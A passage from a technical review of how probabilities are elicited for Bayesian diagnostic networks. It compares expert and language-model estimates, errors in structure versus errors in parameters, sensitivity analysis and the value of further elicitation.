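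Van der Gaag and colleagues also compared the oncologists' individual probabilities with the records of 156 patients, which were detailed enough to estimate 368 of the 900. For 250 of these, or 68%, the oncologists' answer fell within the 95% confidence interval around the estimate. If all their answers had been exactly right, about 95% would have fallen within it, so many of them were wrong.

The 68% figure is rough because the comparison can be too lenient or too strict. The intervals had an average width of 0.25, so around a probability of 0.5 an answer could be wrong by 0.2 in log-odds and still count as a match. But the interval formula gives a width of zero when none or all of the patients had the characteristic. If none did, an answer of 0.02 would count as a mismatch even if the records contained only five such patients. The comparison also doesn't show whether the mismatches were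 mostly too high or too low, which one would need to know to judge whether the errors were shared.

### Staging real patients

In the first published test, by van der Gaag and colleagues, the network gave the correct stage for 94 of 155 patients, or 61%. Because the oncologists had rounded most of their answers to the nearest 5%, the researchers also counted a case as almost correct if the recorded stage's probability was within five percentage points of the most probable stage's. Including these cases raised the figure to nearly 70%. This allowance can only raise the score, although more precise probabilities could also have turned some narrow successes into errors.

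In a later test on 156 patients, the network did less well at first, finding the correct stage for 80, or 51%. The researchers then found that ten of the recorded stages were wrong. Many records also stated that the cancer had spread to certain lymph nodes without saying which test had revealed it, so nobody had entered this information into the network. After the researchers corrected the data and added three variables for missing tests, the network found the correct stage for 132 patients, or 85%, still using the oncologists' rough first estimates of the probabilities.

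Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, in *Evaluation of a Probabilistic Model for Staging of Oesophageal Carcinoma*, give a slightly different version of the second test. They entered the unexplained facts directly, as if they were certain, and got 134 patients right, or 86%. They note that this probably overrates the network a little. Their results for each stage, from the earliest to the most advanced, show which way the remaining mistakes went:

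| Recorded stage | Patients | Correct | Network chose an earlier stage | Network chose a later stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 | 2 | – | 0 |
| IIA | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| IIB | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| III | 47 | 34 | 13 | 0 |
| IVA | 39 | 38 | 1 | 0 |
| IVB | 26 | 23 | 3 | – |

Of the 22 mistakes, 18 made the cancer look less advanced than it was, compared with 67 of 76 before the corrections. Missing information about the cancer's spread explains most of the earlier mistakes and may explain the later ones, because a network without evidence of a metastasis tends to assign too early a stage. But a shared error in the oncologists' numbers, such as too much trust in negative test results, would produce the same pattern. Many small independent errors would be unlikely to place thirteen stage III patients too early and none too late.

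The network therefore only partly supports the simulations. It staged about 85% of patients correctly using rough probabilities, which the oncologists gave at a rate of more than two a minute. But nobody has run the same network with accurate probabilities, so the loss due to the oncologists' errors is unknown. The researchers also corrected the data with the help of the same oncologists who had supplied the probabilities. The 2002 paper states that they re-examined every patient's record, whether or not the network had been right, to avoid favouring the network.

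### Numbers from language models

A language model can supply a thousand probabilities without fatigue, and several research groups have tried using one as the expert. In the largest test, *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) used 80 published networks of up to 50 variables, from fields including medicine, engineering and business. They gave the models the graph and a description of each variable, and asked for every probability. The models included GPT-4o (November 2024 version), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024), DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) and o3 (April 2025), all several generations old by late 2026.

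The researchers measured the distance between a model's answers and the published probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a yes-or-no variable with a true probability p and a stated probability q, it is

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

If the true probability is 0.8, an answer of 0.7 has a divergence of 0.04, and an answer of 0.5 has a divergence of 0.28. For a whole network, the researchers add up the divergences of all the distributions, weighting each by how often its combination of parent values occurs, so errors about rare combinations add little to the total.

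The models were compared mainly with a uniform network, which gives every outcome of a variable the same probability and so contains no knowledge. GPT-4o came closest to the published numbers. All the models that answer without extended reasoning beat the uniform network, though DeepSeek-V3's advantage was not significant at the 5% level. More reasoning did not help, since o3, which uses extended reasoning, did worse than GPT-4o. Asking about each outcome separately usually worked better than asking for the whole distribution at once.

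Beating a uniform network is a weak test, and the measure penalizes wrong answers of 0 only lightly. To avoid infinite values, the researchers replaced each zero with a tiny number. Answering 0 for an event with a probability of 0.01 then gives a divergence of only about 0.18, less than answering 0.5 when the probability is 0.8. In a diagnosis, though, the zero can rule out the right disease. The published numbers are also an imperfect standard, because experts supplied some of them and others are synthetic. Nafar and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen some of the networks in training, because the networks are public.

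The errors were at least partly systematic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of all the models on networks whose probabilities are mostly near 0 or 1, and worst on those with more even probabilities, which suggests that it was overconfident. Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the opposite pattern, and GPT-4o was in between. The researchers also asked a model the same question up to five times and tried different wordings, without much effect on the overall results. Averaging five answers would have cut the standard deviation of the errors by more than half if they had been random noise that changed with every answer. The small effect of repetition is unsurprising because the models ran on a setting that makes their answers almost repeatable, but a builder still cannot count on removing their errors by asking again.

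### Whether the diagnoses suffered

Nafar and colleagues also tested GPT-4o's probabilities on nine data sets in which a network predicts one variable from the others. They used a graph learned from the data and a simpler one in which the predicted variable is the only parent of each of the others. The table gives the macro F1 score. For each possible answer, F1 combines the share of its cases that the network identifies with the share of its predictions of that answer that are correct, and macro F1 is the average over all answers. Random guessing scored 0.50 on average.

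| Data set | Learned graph, GPT-4o's numbers | Learned graph, numbers from data | Simple graph, GPT-4o's numbers | Simple graph, numbers from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House votes | 0.24 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| PhD articles | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Pokémon | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Titanic | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| CAD1 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| CAD2 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
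| Covid | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Puffin | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Trajectories | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The averages combine two very different outcomes. On six of the nine data sets, GPT-4o's numbers did at least as well as numbers from the data with one or both of the graphs. They were never far behind with the other graph, except on CAD2, where the result depended entirely on the graph. On House votes, which concerns voting in the US Congress, they did much worse than guessing. Moderate independent errors around the right values would weaken the evidence and lower the score towards that of a guess. To do worse than a guess, a network has to choose one answer almost every time or treat evidence for one side as evidence for the other, and either suggests errors that lean the same way. DeepSeek-V3's numbers scored 0.93 on the same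 data with the learned graph, so the problem was GPT-4o's answers, not the graph.

A few real cases repaired most of the damage. The researchers treated the model's answer q as if it came from α imaginary cases, and added the real ones:

new probability = (αq + cases with the outcome) / (α + all cases)

If α = 10, the answer is 0.8, and two of five real cases have the outcome, the new probability is (8 + 2)/15 = 0.67. With ten real cases, the average score rose to 0.70 for the learned graph and 0.72 for the simple one, about the same as with all the data. However, the researchers used more than ten cases in total, because they chose α using the remaining training data and learned the graph from all of it.

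Newer systems use a language model's probabilities to diagnose patients in conversation. In *MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 supplied probability tables for 18 diseases, and a separate program chose the questions and applied Bayes' rule to simulated patients' answers. The program diagnosed the patients better than the same models did when they ran the whole conversation themselves. The probabilities were therefore good enough to improve on the models' own diagnoses, but this result does not show how much better the program would have done with correct probabilities.

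Shared errors are a particular risk for such a program because it stops asking questions once the leading disease passes a set probability. If it stops at 0.95 after ten findings whose weights are each overstated by 0.1, the correct posterior is only 0.66, and another question would have been useful. Kesmen and colleagues consider language models better at ranking likelihoods than at putting numbers on them. Their program therefore interprets patients' hesitant answers with five verbal labels, from "very likely" to "very unlikely", but the disease tables still depend on the models' numbers.

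In *ProbMedTOD*, Saley, Gurnani and colleagues (2026) use a language model to estimate the priors and links of a noisy-OR network, but set every leak to 0.001 themselves. A symptom that the graph does not connect to a disease therefore has a probability of 0.001 in patients with that disease, however common it is in the population. Suppose a symptom has a link of 0.5 with disease A and no connection to disease B, but 5% of patients with B have it anyway. The symptom should favour A by about 10 to 1, but in the network it favours A by 500 to 1. Two such symptoms overstate the odds by a factor of 2,500, always in favour of the disease with more of the patient's symptoms in its list. When Onisko and Druzdzel replaced Hepar II's rounded zeros with a small number, its exact size hardly affected how often the network ranked the right disease first, so the small leaks may not affect the ranking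 much here either. The posterior would still be far too extreme, even if the language model had estimated every link correctly.

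## Wrong numbers compared with wrong structure

Many builders believe that an expert's next hour is better spent adding a missing symptom or a missing arrow than refining a probability. They think a network can work well with rough numbers but not with a wrong graph. This belief is hard to test because the two kinds of error have no common unit for comparing, say, three missing arrows with noise of σ = 0.2.

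### A missing arrow as a set of wrong numbers

Leaving out an arrow has the same effect as keeping it but using the same probabilities for every value of the parent. In the cancer network, a brain tumour has a probability of 0.20 with metastatic cancer and 0.05 without. If the builder forgets the arrow between them, the expert can give only one probability for a brain tumour, and the correct one is 0.08. Replacing both 0.20 and 0.05 with 0.08 shifts their log-odds by 0.46 and 0.22. An expert as imprecise as the oncologist could easily make errors of that size.

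The table gives the posterior probability of a brain tumour for two patients. In the three networks with a wrong graph, the expert answers every question correctly.

| Network | Headaches only | Headaches and known metastatic cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.104 | 0.25 |
| No arrow from metastatic cancer to tumour | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| No arrow from tumour to headaches | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Arrow from tumour to headaches reversed | 0.102 | 0.25 |
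| Correct graph, but 0.25 instead of 0.05 for a tumour without metastatic cancer | 0.296 | 0.25 |

For the first patient, the wrong number does far more harm than any of the wrong graphs. For the second patient, the wrong number does no harm, but the first missing arrow cuts the posterior by more than half. Reversing an arrow hardly matters, because the two variables remain connected and the answers to the new questions contain almost the same information.

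Unlike random noise, a missing arrow always makes the probabilities in a table more alike, which removes the parent's influence. An unnecessary arrow does no harm if the expert answers correctly, but it gives the expert more questions to answer.

A fair comparison of wrong numbers and wrong structure could use errors that move the probabilities equally far, or errors that take equally long to correct. For someone building a network, the most useful test would use the mistakes experts actually make. Several experts could each build a network for the same diseases, and researchers could fill in every graph with probabilities from a large set of patient records. Any remaining loss of accuracy would come from the graphs. Researchers could then restore the experts' own probabilities to measure how much those numbers add to that loss.

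### Deleting variables and arrows

In their 2024 study of structure, Onisko and Druzdzel took eight medical networks that software had learned from public data and deleted variables, deleted arrows or reversed arrows, one after another, re-estimating the parameters from the patient records after each change. The re-estimated parameters are like the answers of the expert in the table who has a wrong graph but answers every question about it correctly, so the study largely separates errors in structure from errors in numbers.

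They made the changes in three orders: most important first, least important first, and random. A variable's importance was how much observing it would reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis, on average. An arrow's importance was how much the probabilities of the variable at its head changed with the value of the variable at its tail.

Onisko and Druzdzel first counted correct diagnoses, and most of the networks seemed unaffected by missing variables. But a network given no findings still scores well on that measure if one diagnosis is very common. They therefore switched to the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), calculated for the most common diagnosis in each network. The AUC is the chance that the network gives a random patient with that diagnosis a higher probability of it than a random patient without it. A perfect network scores 1, and one that does no better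 than chance scores 0.5.

| Change | Share changed with little loss in most networks | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Variables deleted | 10–20% | Cardiotocography, Primary Tumor and Spect Heart declined at once when the most important variables went first |
| Arrows deleted | 10–20% | Primary Tumor |
| Arrows reversed | 70% or more | Breast Cancer declined more than the others, from about 70% |

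In the Cardiotocography network, deleting the most important 20% of the variables lowered the AUC from 0.94 to 0.83. Deleting 40% lowered it to 0.64, a loss of more than two-thirds of the network's advantage over chance (0.5).

That is close to a worst case, because an expert is unlikely to forget the most informative findings first. Deleting variables at random is closer to the noise experiments, which disturbed parameters at random. Onisko and Druzdzel report that random deletion did not affect accuracy much.

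The Breast Cancer network declined for a different reason. Reversing all its arrows gave the diagnosis so many parents that its table needed 299,376 distributions, too many for the software to estimate reliably from 286 patients.

The choice of measure affects the conclusion here as much as it did for noise. In *Impact of Bayesian Network Model Structure*, an earlier version of the experiment, Onisko and Druzdzel counted correct diagnoses in six networks. Deleting half of the arrows lowered diagnostic accuracy by only a few percent, and they concluded that structure was "not that important". In 2024 they concluded that structure was important, more so than the parameters.

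Ratnapinda and Druzdzel, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Costs and Benefits of Simplifying Bayesian Networks*, avoided most of this problem by choosing data with more balanced classes, such as handwritten digits and chess positions. In five of their six data sets, the most common class made up no more than 52% of the cases, so a network could not do well just by choosing it. Deleting the weakest arrows, up to about 20% of the total, barely changed accuracy. Accuracy then fell sharply as they began to delete the arrows around the variable the network was predicting.

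### Comparing the losses with those from noise

Onisko and Druzdzel recommend that builders concentrate on the structure and worry less about the overall precision of the parameters. Their two 2024 studies share six data sets, but the Cardiotocography network has 534 parameters in one study and 13,347 in the other. The noise study counted correct diagnoses, while the structure study used the AUC, and each measure misses errors that the other detects.

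With two possible diagnoses, for example, a wrong prior shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount, so the patients' ranking and the AUC do not change, even if many patients get the wrong diagnosis. Deleting the best findings can lower the AUC while leaving the number of correct diagnoses about the same. Because the noise results were not scored by the AUC, the two studies can't establish which kind of error is worse. Together, they do show that a network can tolerate a few small errors of either kind.

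### The same probabilities under three sets of assumptions

A wrong assumption that applies across the whole network can do much more harm than a few missing arrows. *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (Heckerman and Shwe, 2013) used one set of probabilities, covering about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, in three models. In the noisy-OR network, one disease can account for a finding and so make other possible causes less likely. The multimembership model calculated the probability of each disease separately, as if the other diseases could not make the findings depend on one another. The simple Bayes model assumed that every patient has exactly one disease.

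They tested the models on 20 difficult published cases. The patient in the first case had four disorders. The noisy-OR network gave five diseases a probability above 0.5. Of the 50 diseases that the noisy-OR network ranked highest, the multimembership model gave 43 a probability above 0.5, so its expected number of diseases for this patient was more than 21. The simple Bayes model gave none a probability above 0.5.

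To see where the excess comes from, suppose two diseases each have a prior of 0.01, and each causes the same three findings with a link of 0.8 and a leak of 0.001. A patient with all three findings almost certainly has one of the diseases, and each is equally likely, so each has a posterior of about 0.50. The multimembership model counts the three findings in full for both diseases and gives each a posterior above 0.999. The error is almost 3.9 in log-odds, even though every number the expert supplied is correct.

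Heckerman and Shwe judged that the noisy-OR network agreed best with the true diagnoses overall, but in three cases it ranked the patient's only disorder 74th, 116th and 212th. The simple Bayes model, which assumes that a patient has only one disorder, did better in some of the cases where that was true.

The Dutch oesophagus network may be a milder example, because its accuracy rose from 51% to 85% without any change to the oncologists' numbers. But the revision added three variables and also corrected the patient data, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the structure.

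### Changing the model in the 1996 study

Besides adding noise to the networks for liver and bile diseases, Pradhan and colleagues tested three other changes. They first varied the mapping from frequency weights to probabilities. These weights rated how often a disease causes a finding on a five-point scale in the original knowledge base, and the builders had to choose a probability for each point. Changing that probability changes every link with that rating at once, so it resembles a shared error more than noise. Even extreme differences between mappings caused only modest losses. One likely reason is that a sensible mapping keeps the five points in order, so a finding that is more typical of a disease still has a stronger link to it.

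They also reduced the four levels of severity to absent and present, and found no significant effect. A full table for a four-level finding with two four-level parents needs 48 numbers, whereas the two-level version needs 4. *A Case Study in Knowledge Discovery and Elicitation* (2013) reports that coarser categories for test results also made little difference in a network that diagnoses students' misconceptions.

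The third test used patients with diseases that were not in the network, which lowered performance modestly. The network cannot diagnose a disease it does not contain, so a patient with no other disease gets no correct diagnosis, even if average performance falls only slightly. As with noise, the study's score can also hide changes in individual diagnoses.

Henrion and colleagues cite all these results as evidence that it is "much more important to obtain the correct qualitative information" than precise numbers. By qualitative information they mean which diseases and findings exist and how they are related. But they inferred this from the small effects of imprecise numbers. They also needed to show that structural errors do more harm, and they report no such result. Their only test of an omission, the missing diseases, also had a modest effect, and they did not try deleting findings or arrows.

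They also argue that experts are more comfortable describing relationships than giving probabilities. This is a good reason to begin with the structure, but it concerns how easy the information is to get rather than how useful it is.

### Fewer questions and a less accurate table

A builder can also deliberately accept a slightly wrong structure to ask fewer questions, as with the noisy-OR. In *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, Drury, Barons and Smith (2025) measured the error that several such simplifications introduce into one table from a heart-disease network. The table gives the probability of anxiety for each combination of hypertension, depression, sex and sleep duration, and needs 24 parameters. The network's builders had estimated it from more than 200,000 health records, so Drury and colleagues treated it as correct.

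For each method, they searched for the version closest to the correct table and added up the differences in the probability of anxiety over the 24 combinations. The average errors below are their totals divided by 24.

| Simplification | Parameters | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Drop one parent (depression) | 12 | 0.027 |
| Merge two parents into one yes-or-no variable | 8 | 0.021 |
| Sort all combinations into two groups | 2 | 0.053 |
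| Let each parent act independently, as in the noisy-OR and its relatives | 9 | 0.023 |
| Let groups of parents act independently | 14 | 0.015 |

Drury and colleagues write that the method with independent parents was more accurate than merging two parents, but in their figures merging was slightly more accurate and used one fewer parameter.

These errors are much smaller than the width of the oncologist's interval, 0.6 to 0.9, but small errors matter more when a probability is low, as it often is for anxiety in this table. An error of 0.023 in a probability of 0.05 shifts its log-odds by 0.17 or 0.28, depending on the direction. The figures are also best cases, because the search used the correct answers. An expert would have to choose the simplification without them and then estimate its parameters.

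The simplification could still be worthwhile if the remaining questions are easier to answer well. Maaskant and Druzdzel tested this in *An Independence of Causal Interactions Model for Opposing Influences*, using a relative of the noisy-OR that also allows causes that make the effect less likely. They had 24 students play a computer game with four yes-or-no inputs and a result of success or failure. After 160 trials, each student estimated the probability of success for each of the 16 combinations of inputs, and separately estimated the strength of each input and the leak.

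The researchers compared both sets of answers with the frequencies each student had seen. The average distance was 0.238 for the simplified model and 0.257 for the full table, or errors of about 17 and 18 percentage points. The difference was not statistically significant, so five estimates were about as good as sixteen. However, the game followed the simplified model, so using that model introduced no structural error. The researchers also excluded one student who had apparently confused helpful inputs with harmful ones, a mistake a real expert could make.

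When an expert answers fewer questions, the wording of each one matters more. Drużdżel describes two ways to ask for a noisy-OR parameter. The expert can assume that all the other causes in the network are absent, or that all other causes of any kind are absent. If the leak and link probabilities are both 0.05, the correct answer to the first question is 0.0975 and the correct answer to the second is 0.05. A builder who enters the first answer as the link probability makes that probability nearly twice as large as it should be.

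The same trade-off arises when the numbers come from patients. *Learning Bayesian network parameters from small data sets* (2001) uses the noisy-OR to estimate parameters for Hepar II, because many combinations of causes occurred in few or none of the patient records. To estimate the probability for a rare combination, a full table would have to rely on those few patients, whereas the noisy-OR can use patients who have only one of the causes. When an expert supplies the numbers, having fewer to estimate saves her time. For a variable with ten parents, Maaskant and Druzdzel's model requires 21 questions instead of 1,024, so she could spend almost fifty times as long on each.

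## When further elicitation stops being worthwhile

An expert with more time for each question can use a slower, more careful method, but few of a network's parameters are worth the extra time. The builder has to find those few and decide when to stop. In 2000, Coupé and colleagues proposed a procedure for this in which the expert first gives rough numbers and then improves only some of them.

### Rough numbers first

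The procedure is a cycle of four steps.

1. The expert gives every parameter quickly, on a probability scale, with a plausible interval that errs on the wide side.
2. The builder varies each parameter, and each pair of parameters, over its plausible interval. She records how far the probabilities of interest move, both before any findings and for several kinds of patient.
3. From the parameters with large effects, she picks those that someone can still improve. Such a parameter has a wide interval and an untapped source of information, such as reference lotteries, a panel of experts, a literature search or new patient records.
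4. She weighs the time and money that each improvement would take against its benefit, for instance the number of additional correct diagnoses.

The expert then reassesses the parameters that remain, and the cycle starts again. The builder also has to recheck parameters that earlier seemed to have little effect, because changing other numbers can change their effects. She stops when the network behaves satisfactorily, when the expected improvement no longer justifies the work, or when nobody knows enough to make the numbers more accurate.

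Step 2 uses plausible intervals because the parameter with the most influence may not be the best one to refine next. For the prior probability of coma in the cancer network, the most urgent parameter is the probability of raised calcium without metastatic cancer. Varying it over its interval changes the probability of coma by 0.086. Among patients with metastatic cancer, the probability of raised calcium has more influence than the probability of a brain tumour, but the expert is much less sure about the tumour probability, so Coupé and colleagues suggest refining that one before the calcium probability.

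Step 3 strengthens the case. If the builder treats the intervals as 95% confidence intervals and wants to halve each one using patient records, she needs about 50 patients with metastatic cancer for the tumour parameter. She needs almost 1,000 patients for the calcium parameter, because its interval is already narrow.

### A test on a heart defect

Coupé (2000) describes a test of the idea that she carried out with Peek, Ottenkamp and Habbema in *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision-Theoretic Networks*. Their network concerned ventricular septal defect, a hole in the wall between the heart's two lower chambers, in babies aged three to six months. It had 38 variables and 1,298 parameters. Logical constraints fixed 560 of the parameters, which left 738 to assess.

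The researchers filled in the same graph three times. In the first version, every outcome of a variable had the same probability unless a constraint ruled it out. A researcher without medical training produced the second in seven hours, using the literature and verbal descriptions such as "rare". A senior children's heart specialist supplied the third in about 25 hours. The researchers took his version as the standard and asked how many of his numbers the other two would need to match it.

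They looked at two probabilities that largely determine a patient's outlook: that the hole greatly increases blood flow through the lungs, and that resistance in the lungs' blood vessels is still normal. For each of five patient profiles, they ranked the parameters by the slope of the sensitivity function. Then they replaced the tables of the most influential variables with the specialist's, one at a time.

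On the five profiles, only two replacements were needed to bring the uniform version's blood-flow predictions close to the specialist's, and three made both versions' predictions for vessel resistance much closer to his. But in the non-specialist's version, the blood-flow predictions for two profiles with conflicting findings rose and fell over the first seven replacements before settling.

The results for 36 real patients were weaker. The table gives the average distance from the specialist's prediction, leaving out patients whose prediction followed from the constraints.

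| Tables replaced | Blood flow, uniform version | Blood flow, non-specialist's version | Resistance, uniform version | Resistance, non-specialist's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.44 |

The uniform version improved on both probabilities. The non-specialist's version improved little on blood flow and ended up further from the specialist on resistance than it began. Coupé leaves the reason open, but some of the non-specialist's errors may have cancelled out. If one table raises the log-odds by 0.5 too much and another lowers them by 0.5 too much, the posterior is right, and correcting only one table makes it wrong. A builder who checks the network after each correction could then stop too early because the first few seem to make it worse.

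The test has other limits. The researchers had no reliable outcomes for the 36 patients, so they measured agreement with the specialist, not accuracy. They counted tables rather than the hours the specialist would have saved. They also ran only one round and ranked the parameters by slope instead of by effect over a plausible interval, so they tested a simplified form of the procedure.

Even so, two of their findings help a builder decide when to stop. The specialist's version was about as sensitive to its parameters as the uniform one, so a builder can't expect the slopes to shrink as the numbers improve. Better numbers reduce the expert's uncertainty instead. The three versions also largely agreed on which variables mattered most, although the uniform version missed some that were further away in the graph. This suggests that a builder can choose the next questions sensibly while most of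 the numbers are still rough.

Sometimes sensitivity analysis shows that no single probability is worth refining. Coupé describes a network for Wilson's disease, an inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the liver. Coloured rings around the cornea are strong evidence for the disease, yet for patients with these rings, varying any one parameter from 0 to 1 could not raise the posterior by much. To compensate, the builders had set the prior at one in 200, which is very high even for a hospital clinic. Coupé suspects that the network is missing arrows or variables and has too many probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. In such a case the builder should re-examine the graph instead of eliciting more precise probabilities.

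### What an exact answer is worth

To weigh benefits against costs in step 4, the builder needs both on the same scale. The value of perfect information, the expected gain from learning a quantity exactly before deciding, provides one. For a parameter x, it is

value = average payoff if the doctor learns x and then chooses − payoff of the best single choice without learning x

Let x be the probability of a brain tumour given no metastatic cancer, and suppose it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.25. Treating a patient who has a tumour gains 0.8, treating one who doesn't loses 0.2, and not treating has a payoff of 0. The doctor should therefore treat when the probability of a tumour is above 0.2.

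If she treats everyone with severe headaches, her average gain per patient in the clinic, counting those without headaches, is

0.8 × 0.8(0.04 + 0.8x) − 0.2 × 0.6(0.96 − 0.8x) = 0.608x − 0.0896

This is positive only when x is above its flip point of 0.147. At the average x of 0.125, treating would lose her 0.0136, so without further information she shouldn't treat. If she could learn x, she would treat whenever it was above 0.147. The chance of that is 0.41, and her average gain would then be 0.0312. Knowing x exactly is therefore worth 0.41 × 0.0312 = 0.0128 per patient. Patients without headaches add nothing to this value, because their posterior stays below 0.2 for every plausible x.

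If one unit on this scale is worth $5,000, the information is worth $64 per patient, or $6,400 for a clinic that will see a hundred such patients. No interview yields a perfect answer, so this is the most the clinic should pay. The builder can skip the next interview if it costs more than perfect information would be worth. By this rule, none of the other four parameters that affect this diagnosis is worth further elicitation on its own, because each one's flip point lies outside its plausible interval.

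The result depends on how likely the expert thinks the different values are, so the two ends of an interval are not enough to calculate it. If she considers 0.05 the most likely value of x, and the probability falls linearly to zero at 0 and 0.25, perfect information is worth 0.0044, about a third as much.

Sometimes the builder can improve a decision without asking the expert anything further. *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks* (2013) points out that a decision under uncertainty about a probability requires only that probability's expected value. If the expert considers every value of x from 0 to 0.25 equally likely, the builder should enter the average, 0.125, instead of the expert's first answer of 0.05. This raises the posterior for a patient with headaches from 0.104 to 0.178, so a doctor who treats above 0.15 would now treat the patient.

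### Narrowing the interval in steps

An interview usually narrows the interval that contains x but leaves some uncertainty. Suppose the builder learns from each interview which half of the remaining interval contains x. The table gives the total value per patient for the payoffs above and for a slightly different pair, under which the doctor treats when the probability is above 0.24.

| What the doctor knows about x | Gain 0.8, loss 0.2 | Gain 0.76, loss 0.24 |
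|---|---|---|
| only that it is between 0 and 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| which half it is in | 0.0122 | 0 |
| which quarter | 0.0122 | 0.0044 |
| which eighth | 0.0127 | 0.0044 |
| its exact value | 0.0128 | 0.0044 |

With a cutoff of 0.2, one interview captures 95% of the value of perfect information. If x is in the upper half, its average is 0.1875, and treating gains 0.0244. This happens half the time, so the interview is worth 0.0122 on average. The remaining 0.0006 is hard to get because it comes from values of x near the flip point, where treating and not treating are almost equally good, another instance of the flat maximum.

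With a cutoff of 0.24, the flip point is 0.189. Even if the first interview places x in the upper half of its range, the average there is 0.1875, just too low to justify treatment. Neither answer can change the doctor's decision, so the first interview is worth nothing. The second can identify the top quarter, where treatment is worthwhile, and it provides nearly all of the available gain of 0.0044.

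The returns to elicitation therefore don't always diminish from the start. Suppose an interview costs $300 and one unit is again worth $5,000. With the lower cutoff, a single interview pays for itself after five patients. With the higher cutoff, two interviews would pay for themselves after 28 patients, but a builder who considers only the next interview would stop immediately.

### Comparing the next hour with its cost

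The builder needs to know what an hour of the expert's time will achieve, which is different from what the truth might be. Heckerman and Jimison (2013) base their method on this distinction in *A Perspective on Confidence and Its Use in Focusing Attention*. For each doubtful number, the expert roughly estimates how likely she is to give various answers after more work, and what the work would cost. The builder then computes the value of learning those answers and recommends the work only if the value exceeds the cost.

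If the expert is sure that another hour of thought would leave her estimate of x below 0.14, that hour is worth nothing, however wrong her estimate may be, because the decision changes only at the cutoff of 0.2. A survey of patients might still be worth paying for, because it could move the estimate above 0.2.

In Heckerman and Jimison's example, a man can bet $5,000 at even odds on a football team. He thinks there is a 50% chance that an hour's analysis would put his probability of a win between 0.5 and 0.6. The hour would cost him $50, and in their simulation the analysis was worth about $150, so he should do it. A normal distribution with quartiles at 0.5 and 0.6 gives about $110, which is also more than the cost. They ask only for quartiles because specifying the full distribution precisely would probably take longer than the extra analysis.

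The next hour could also be spent refining something other than a probability. Poh and Horvitz (2013), in *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*, compute the value of several kinds of refinement for a host choosing between an indoor and an outdoor party. An outdoor party is worth 1 in sunshine and 0 in rain, and an indoor party is worth 0.57 in sunshine and 0.67 in rain. The probability of rain is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. Some of their arithmetic is wrong, and correcting it changes the conclusion.

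| Refinement | Value as printed | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the probability of rain | 0.0224 | 0.0227 |
| Assess more carefully how good an indoor party would be | 0.0273 | 0.0044 |
| Split "rain" into drizzle and downpour | 0.3008 | 0.0008 |

Splitting "rain" raises the host's expected value by 0.0008, to 0.6208, rather than by the printed 0.3008. The printed figure assumes an expected value of 0.9208 after the split, when neither party could then be worth more than 0.63 on average. The calculation for the indoor party uses probabilities that add up to 1.04. As a result, the printed figures make splitting "rain" look more than ten times as valuable as learning its probability. The first row places the switch between indoors and outdoors at a 0.38 chance of rain instead of 0.39, but this error makes almost no difference.

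After correction, refining the probability of rain is the most worthwhile refinement. One invented example about a party isn't enough to settle whether builders should generally work on numbers or on structure, but the correction removes a striking figure from the case for finer categories.

### Forty extra hours on Pathfinder

Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, estimated the value of about 40 hours of additional work by comparing two versions of Pathfinder, the network for diseases of the lymph system. The simple version treated all findings as independent given the disease, and the detailed version included arrows between findings.

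| | Simple version | Detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| Defining diseases and findings | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Building the graph | – | 35 hours |
| Assessing probabilities | 40 hours | 39 hours |
| Probabilities in the network | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities the expert gave | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Average loss per case | 340 micromorts | 16 micromorts |

A pathologist other than the project's expert entered her microscope findings for 53 cases. The expert read her findings for each case and gave his own probabilities for the diseases, which served as the gold standard. The loss is the difference in expected outcome between the diagnosis that is best by his probabilities and the one that is best by the network's. Heckerman and Nathwani measured the loss in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death.

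The expert was willing to pay $20 to avoid one micromort, so the detailed version was worth about $6,000 more per case. At a combined rate of $400 an hour for expert and builder, 40 extra hours cost $16,000, and the work paid for itself after three cases. His price for a micromort was unusually high, but even at $2 the work would have paid for itself after 25 cases.

The simple version's best diagnosis agreed with the gold standard in 47 of the 53 cases and the detailed version's in 50, so all the losses came from a few patients. The average and standard deviation imply that a single patient accounted for at least 47% of the simple version's total loss. Heckerman and Nathwani put the probability of such a large difference between the versions arising by chance at 8%. The same expert supplied the network's probabilities, the gold standard and the values of the outcomes, so the evaluation measures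 how well each version reproduced his judgment.

The $6,000 is a return on extra hours spent on the graph, since the expert spent almost the same time on probabilities for both versions. But work on the graph can also improve the numbers, as it did here. In five of the 12 cases where the expert rated the detailed version clearly better, one reason was that the questions had been easier to answer. For the simple version, he had to give the probability of each colour of a large cell's interior for a given disease, mentally averaging over the cell types. For the detailed version, he gave the probability of each cell type and then of each colour for that type.

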